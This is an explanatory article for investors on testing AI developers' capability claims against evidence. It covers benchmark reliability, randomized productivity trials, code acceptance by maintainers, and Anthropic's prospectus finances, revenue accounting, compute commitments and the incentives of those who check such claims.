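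#### Succeeding every time

Giving a model many attempts can make a rare success look like the dependable skill that engineers need. If a model gets each step right 98 percent of the time, it will finish a 20-step job without an error only 67 percent of the time (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67).

Google researchers measured this problem in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., November 2026). Its 544 questions are easy for people, and the researchers built them from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. They averaged 86 percent when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of the same question. Most of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so the figure for text alone would be higher.

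METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a skilled person needs. In August 2025 it estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50 percent chance of finishing tasks of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. For an 80 percent chance, the tasks had to be much shorter, about 25 minutes. Models have improved a great deal since then, but an investor who hears that a model "does a day's work" should still ask how often it succeeds.

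### From ability to useful work

The best evidence about whether AI does useful work comes from controlled trials. Researchers decide at random which tasks people may do with AI, then compare how long the two groups of tasks take. Without random assignment, people might use AI mainly for the easy tasks, which would make it look more useful than it is.

METR ran a trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers, who completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. They took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. This result is a good reason to discount the customer surveys of time saved that companies often use to support their claims.

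In February 2026, METR reported on a second trial with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Programmers who had taken part in the first trial now took 18 percent less time with AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Newly recruited programmers took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. The true savings were probably larger, because 30 to 50 percent of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and those are likely to be the tasks where AI helps most. METR decided to redesign the experiment.

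Cui and colleagues found a clearer gain in a larger study, *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*. It covered 4,867 programmers in trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Those who received an AI coding assistant completed 26 percent more tasks. The standard error was about 10 percentage points, so the true gain could have been from about 6 to 46 percent. The study counted completed tasks, which may differ in value.

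People who use AI to work faster can also learn less. In January 2026 Anthropic published a trial in which 52 engineers, mostly junior, learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI help finished only slightly sooner, but averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterward, compared with 67 percent for those who worked without it. That difference matters to an employer whose staff must later check the model's code.

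All these trials used models from 2025 or earlier, so their results are a poor guide to how much time today's models save. METR's 2026 estimate that Anthropic's research was moving about twice as fast is newer, but it did not come from a randomized trial. A developer with tens of billions of dollars that makes a large productivity claim in 2027 could pay for a randomized trial of its current model, so investors should ask why if it offers only customer quotes.

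#### Would anyone accept the code?

Automatic grading checks whether a program works, but the people who maintain the program also want code that others can understand and that fits the rest of the project. In March 2026, METR published a study in which maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to their own projects. They would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic grading.

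FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October, grades AI-written code changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent, the best result in Anthropic's own comparison. This benchmark tests the claim about a skilled engineer more directly, since few employers would keep an engineer if colleagues had to reject half their work. But its tasks are harder than those in SWE-bench, so the score doesn't mean that half of all Claude's code is unusable.

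#### A private test

The most convincing test uses work the developer has never seen. A company could take 100 finished jobs from its own records, give the model the same instructions its staff received, and ask reviewers to grade the results without knowing who produced them. Epoch AI did something similar when it tested models on its own staff's work.

The reviewers should also record how long the checking takes. If an engineer's work costs $200 per job, for example, 100 jobs cost $20,000.

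| | Better model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Model's fee, at $3 a job | $300 | $300 |
| Checking, at $100 an hour | $5,000 (half an hour each) | $10,000 (an hour each) |
| Jobs an engineer must redo | $6,000 (30 jobs) | $10,000 (50 jobs) |
| Total | $11,300 | $20,300 |

The better model saves 44 percent, while the weaker one costs slightly more than using no AI. The model's fee barely affects either result. An investor can ask a few large customers for these figures, preferably ones the developer did not recommend.

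The customer also needs to know that the model did the work. Presto's investors did not know that people in other countries were entering the orders. On a podcast that the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn transcribed, Gary Marcus cited a Reuters report that people were still involved behind the scenes in Muse, Meta's AI agent. Human help is legitimate if the company discloses it, but it will make the product's costs grow with every customer.

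### From useful work to cash

Even a model that passes all these tests may earn little if competitors sell something similar. Marcus said on the same podcast that no developer now keeps a lead for more than two weeks, and that the price of a given amount of AI output had fallen at least a thousandfold in two or three years. Investors therefore have to read a developer's financial accounts as well as the test results.

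#### Do customers stay?

Anthropic's net revenue retention of about 900 percent is unusually high, but the measure can hide the loss of customers. Suppose ten customers pay $100,000 each. If nine leave and the tenth increases its spending to $9 million, retention is still 900 percent. An investor should ask how many customers left and how much revenue comes from the largest ones.

Two unnamed customers each accounted for 12 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, 龙's Chinese summary of Reuters' reporting on the draft prospectus. By September 2026, about 250 customers had each brought in more than $10 million over 12 months, so the company probably depends less on those two now.

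Many of these customers can cut their spending or leave with little or no notice. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reported that in June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to earn, less than its revenue for that quarter. Because customers can leave so easily, present revenue is good evidence about Claude, but future revenue is hard to predict. Anthropic has been offering lower prices to customers who commit to several years. As more of them accept, its revenue will become steadier but will be weaker evidence of whether customers are satisfied.

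#### Whose revenue is it?

If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists Amazon's share as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods can comply with US accounting rules, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). The right method depends on who controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product.

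The choice made a large difference to OpenAI's reported revenue. News reports in September put its annualized revenue at $70 billion, but that figure was an attempt to apply Anthropic's method for investors who wanted a direct comparison. OpenAI's own method gave $50 billion.

OpenAI told investors and staff that Anthropic's method inflated its revenue by billions of dollars. The effect was much smaller in 2025. 龙 reported that Amazon and Google handled 47 percent of Anthropic's sales that year and kept about 16 cents of each dollar of those sales, or $351 million. Subtracting that would have cut Anthropic's revenue of $4.6 billion by about 8 percent. At the same proportions, the amount for the first nine months of 2026 would be about $2.5 billion, so OpenAI's claim of billions is plausible for this year. That would still be only 8 percent of revenue and would not explain thirteenfold growth.

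Annualized revenue can mislead investors. A company calculates it by multiplying a recent month's sales by 12, or a recent quarter's by four. If monthly sales rise steadily from $100 million in January to $750 million in December, the company takes in $5.1 billion that year but can announce annualized revenue of $9 billion. Summarizing a Bloomberg report, 董 writes in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”* that Anthropic took in $4.6 billion in 2025 but had announced annualized revenue of more than $9 billion. OpenAI expected to take in about $35 billion in 2026, half the annualized revenue it forecast for the end of that year.

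Rapid growth produces such a gap without dishonesty. But the annualized figure is a forecast that sales will not fall. The finance professor Aswath Damodaran compared studying it to reading a kindergartner's report card.

#### What is left after computing costs?

Anthropic's profit margin depends heavily on which computing costs an investor counts. In the first half of 2026 the company took in $16.3 billion, and Kahn put the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion, which left about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that all computing and infrastructure took 55 percent of revenue, which left 45 cents. After its remaining expenses, Anthropic had an operating loss of about 4 cents on the dollar.

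Most of the gap between 85 and 45 cents is research, including the training of new models. (Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research computing alone, which is more than the total for all computing under Zinner's percentage, so they are probably using different definitions.) A company can describe research as an investment in growth that it could cut later. But Anthropic has little room to cut research, because more than 80 percent of its third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old. The 45 cents is therefore the better guide to what a claim about Claude's abilities is worth to shareholders.

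Adjusted figures need the same care. Anthropic reported an adjusted operating margin of 15 percent for the third quarter, according to Nolan, but this left out roughly $3.1 billion of stock-based pay and charges for matching employees' donations. Anthropic blamed that quarter's operating loss mainly on the donation charges and on $5 billion of computing rented at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts.

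#### A loss that came from success

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, even though its operating loss was only $693 million. Almost all of the difference came from its convertible notes. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and may exchange the loan for shares. If those shares become worth $5 billion, the company may have to record a debt of $5 billion and report the extra $4 billion as a loss, even though it hasn't paid out any money.

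The same thing happened on a smaller scale in 2025, when an accounting charge made up $34 billion of a $42 billion loss, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic's cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026, at $3.9 billion.

The loss grew because investors valued Anthropic more highly, so it isn't evidence that Claude works badly. But it does reflect a real cost to the other shareholders, who end up with a smaller part of the company because the noteholders receive shares worth far more than they lent.

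#### The computing bill

By late October, analysts put Anthropic's commitments to suppliers at about $800 billion. A week later the company put the total at $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. At the third quarter's pace, annual revenue is about $68 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. Spread over ten years, they would come to about $90 billion a year.

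The total is more than Anthropic would have to pay in all circumstances, because some of the agreements are much easier to leave than others. The table combines Zinner's account with Rijo's newer figure for Google.

| Supplier | Amount | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About $121.3 billion, through July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't remedy it |
| Amazon | $110 billion, through April 2036 | On the same condition |
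| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, through May 2033 | On the same condition, or for parts of the capacity that Microsoft never delivers |
| SpaceX's AI business | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | From early 2027, with 90 days' notice |

A company that secretly expected its models to stall would take a serious risk by signing the first three contracts. The contracts are therefore some evidence that Anthropic's managers believe their own forecasts, and better evidence than an essay. But managers can be sincere and wrong, and much of the money at risk belongs to investors. If demand is lower than expected, Anthropic will still owe the minimum payments as customers leave.

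#### Suppliers who are also investors

Several of these suppliers own shares in Anthropic. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion of stock under an agreement signed in March and may provide up to $20 billion more. Amazon bought about $5 billion and may add $15 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and finances the rent. Google, Amazon and Microsoft are also customers, because they use Claude themselves or in their products.

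When a supplier invests in its own customer, demand can look stronger than it is. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends the money on the cloud company's computers. The cloud company reports $10 billion of sales, and its shareholders may conclude that AI is booming, even though no outside customer has bought anything. If the cloud company then spends $2 billion on the developer's models, the developer's revenue rises as well.

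More than 11,900 customers each pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, so its sales are too large and too widely spread for this to explain most of them. But this is another reason not to treat Google's or Amazon's investment as an expert judgment of Claude.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that this was making trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reported the Bank's estimate that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, about 8 percent of all bonds from financially sound companies. Although the Bank was not judging whether the models work, its warning matters to investors because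 a single disappointing model could hurt the developer, its suppliers and their lenders at once, so someone who owns shares in all of them is less diversified than they may think.

### Who does the checking

| Who | What they can see | Who pays them |
|---|---|---|
| Underwriters | The company's records and managers, in confidence | The company and selling shareholders, through a discount on the shares |
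| Investment funds | The prospectus, roadshow meetings, the product and its customers | Their own clients |
| Financial research firms | Public filings, press reports and market data | Mostly subscribers |
| Short sellers | Public documents, customers and former employees | Themselves, if the share price falls |
| Independent evaluators | The public product, and sometimes unreleased models or internal records | Donors, governments or the developers |

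The people with the best access to a company's test records usually depend on the company for that access. Underwriters can demand the records and have a legal reason to, since careful investigation is their defense if investors sue. But they earn nothing if they persuade the company not to sell its shares. Michael Parekh, a former Goldman Sachs analyst, noted that Goldman took the leading role in the SpaceX and Anthropic offerings and in OpenAI's planned one. Its bankers may be unusually well placed to recognize an inflated claim, but they also have an incentive to please three very large clients.

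Short sellers have the opposite bias because they gain from finding exaggeration and from persuading others that they have found it. They also need evidence they can publish, which is easier to get about missing revenue than about a model's reliability.

Independent evaluators know the most about testing models, but developers decide much of what they see and may partly fund them. For example, in December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 percent on Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, though it said OpenAI had agreed not to train on them. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10 percent. The two tests used different versions of the model, different setups and somewhat different questions, so the gap doesn't show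 that OpenAI cheated. But readers of the original announcement didn't know about the funding, so they could not take it into account.

Developers also influence opinion by choosing who tries a model first. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive but complained that enthusiasts, but not skeptics, had received early access. Investors who read only launch-day reviews will therefore get an overly favorable picture.

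#### What investors did before the 2026 listings

Before Anthropic published its prospectus, outsiders tried to estimate its finances from partial information. PitchBook (2026) used computing data to estimate a gross margin of about 44 percent for the second quarter. It calculated that a valuation of $965 billion required a margin of 40 to 50 percent and revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. If the margin fell below 35 percent, the shares would be worth 70 to 81 percent less. PitchBook added that no disclosure could confirm the revenue forecast.

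The prospectus later showed that Anthropic had about 45 percent of its revenue left after all computing costs in the first half of the year. PitchBook's estimate was very close, although a gross margin normally excludes research costs. Anthropic then sold its shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. If the revenue it needs rises in proportion to its valuation, buyers were counting on revenue of roughly $540 billion to $700 billion in 2030, at least eight times its pace in the third quarter.

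Others waited for better information. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* listed what was missing, including audited earnings, cash flow and how much the company relied on its largest customers. The short seller Jim Chanos said on the podcast with Marcus that he wanted to see how Anthropic and OpenAI defined profitability. When the shares went on sale, the investor Ken Fisher told Krudy that there are often better times to buy long after a company goes public.

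Almost all of these checks were financial, which makes sense because analysts know how to read accounts. But even the financial evidence was incomplete. Rijo notes that the third-quarter figures in the amended prospectus were unaudited. The underwriters have not published what they tested, so nobody outside the offering can tell whether they reran any benchmarks.

### Do share prices expose AI washing?

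A company gains little from exaggerated claims if investors quickly see through them. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) tested whether they do, using data on Chinese non-financial companies from early 2018 to mid-2025. The researchers scored how far each company's words and images about AI went beyond its investment in AI. Companies with high scores had unusually good share returns shortly after their disclosures, followed by significant losses six to twelve months later.

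Long-term institutional investors tended to sell when a company exaggerated, while short-term investors tended to buy. Some investors can therefore detect AI washing, but their selling didn't stop the initial price rise. Short-term investors may not care whether a claim is true if they expect to sell within weeks.

The study has limits. Companies that talk a lot about AI may also belong to fashionable industries whose shares rise and fall for other reasons. Most of these companies presumably use AI rather than develop it, so investors could compare what they say about AI with what they spend on it. That comparison wouldn't help with Anthropic, because its spending is certainly large enough to match what it says.

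An older study suggests that the correction can take more than a year, or longer than the period researchers study. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) examined companies that adopted internet-style names in 1998 and 1999. Their shares gained about 74 percent more than expected in the ten days around the announcement, whether or not the companies did much business online. The study found no reversal in the period it covered, which ended before the dot-com crash.

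Anthropic's rise on its first day of trading is therefore weak evidence that its claims are sound. If the Chinese pattern applied to Anthropic, any correction would come between about May and November 2027. The end of the lock-up and new results from competitors will also affect the price in those months, so a fall alone would not show that the company had exaggerated.

Investors can also compare what a company says in different places. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) describes companies that use cautious language in their annual reports and make bolder claims in videos, investor presentations and social media posts. As with Anthropic's prospectus, lawyers' caution may explain the difference. But if a company advertises that its model does the work of a skilled engineer and writes in its prospectus that the model "assists" engineers,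 investors should rely on the prospectus.

### Questions to ask

A developer with a sound claim should be able to answer most of these questions with numbers:

- Who ran the test, with what setup, how many attempts and at what cost?
- How does the model score on problems written after its training ended?
- How often does it succeed five times out of five on the same task?
- What share of its work do customers accept unchanged, and how long do they spend checking it?
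- How often do people employed by the developer step in?
- How many customers left or cut their spending in the past year?
- What remains of each dollar of revenue after partners' shares and all computing costs, including research?
- How much revenue comes from companies that also invest in the developer or supply it?
- Would the developer put the claim in its prospectus in the same words?
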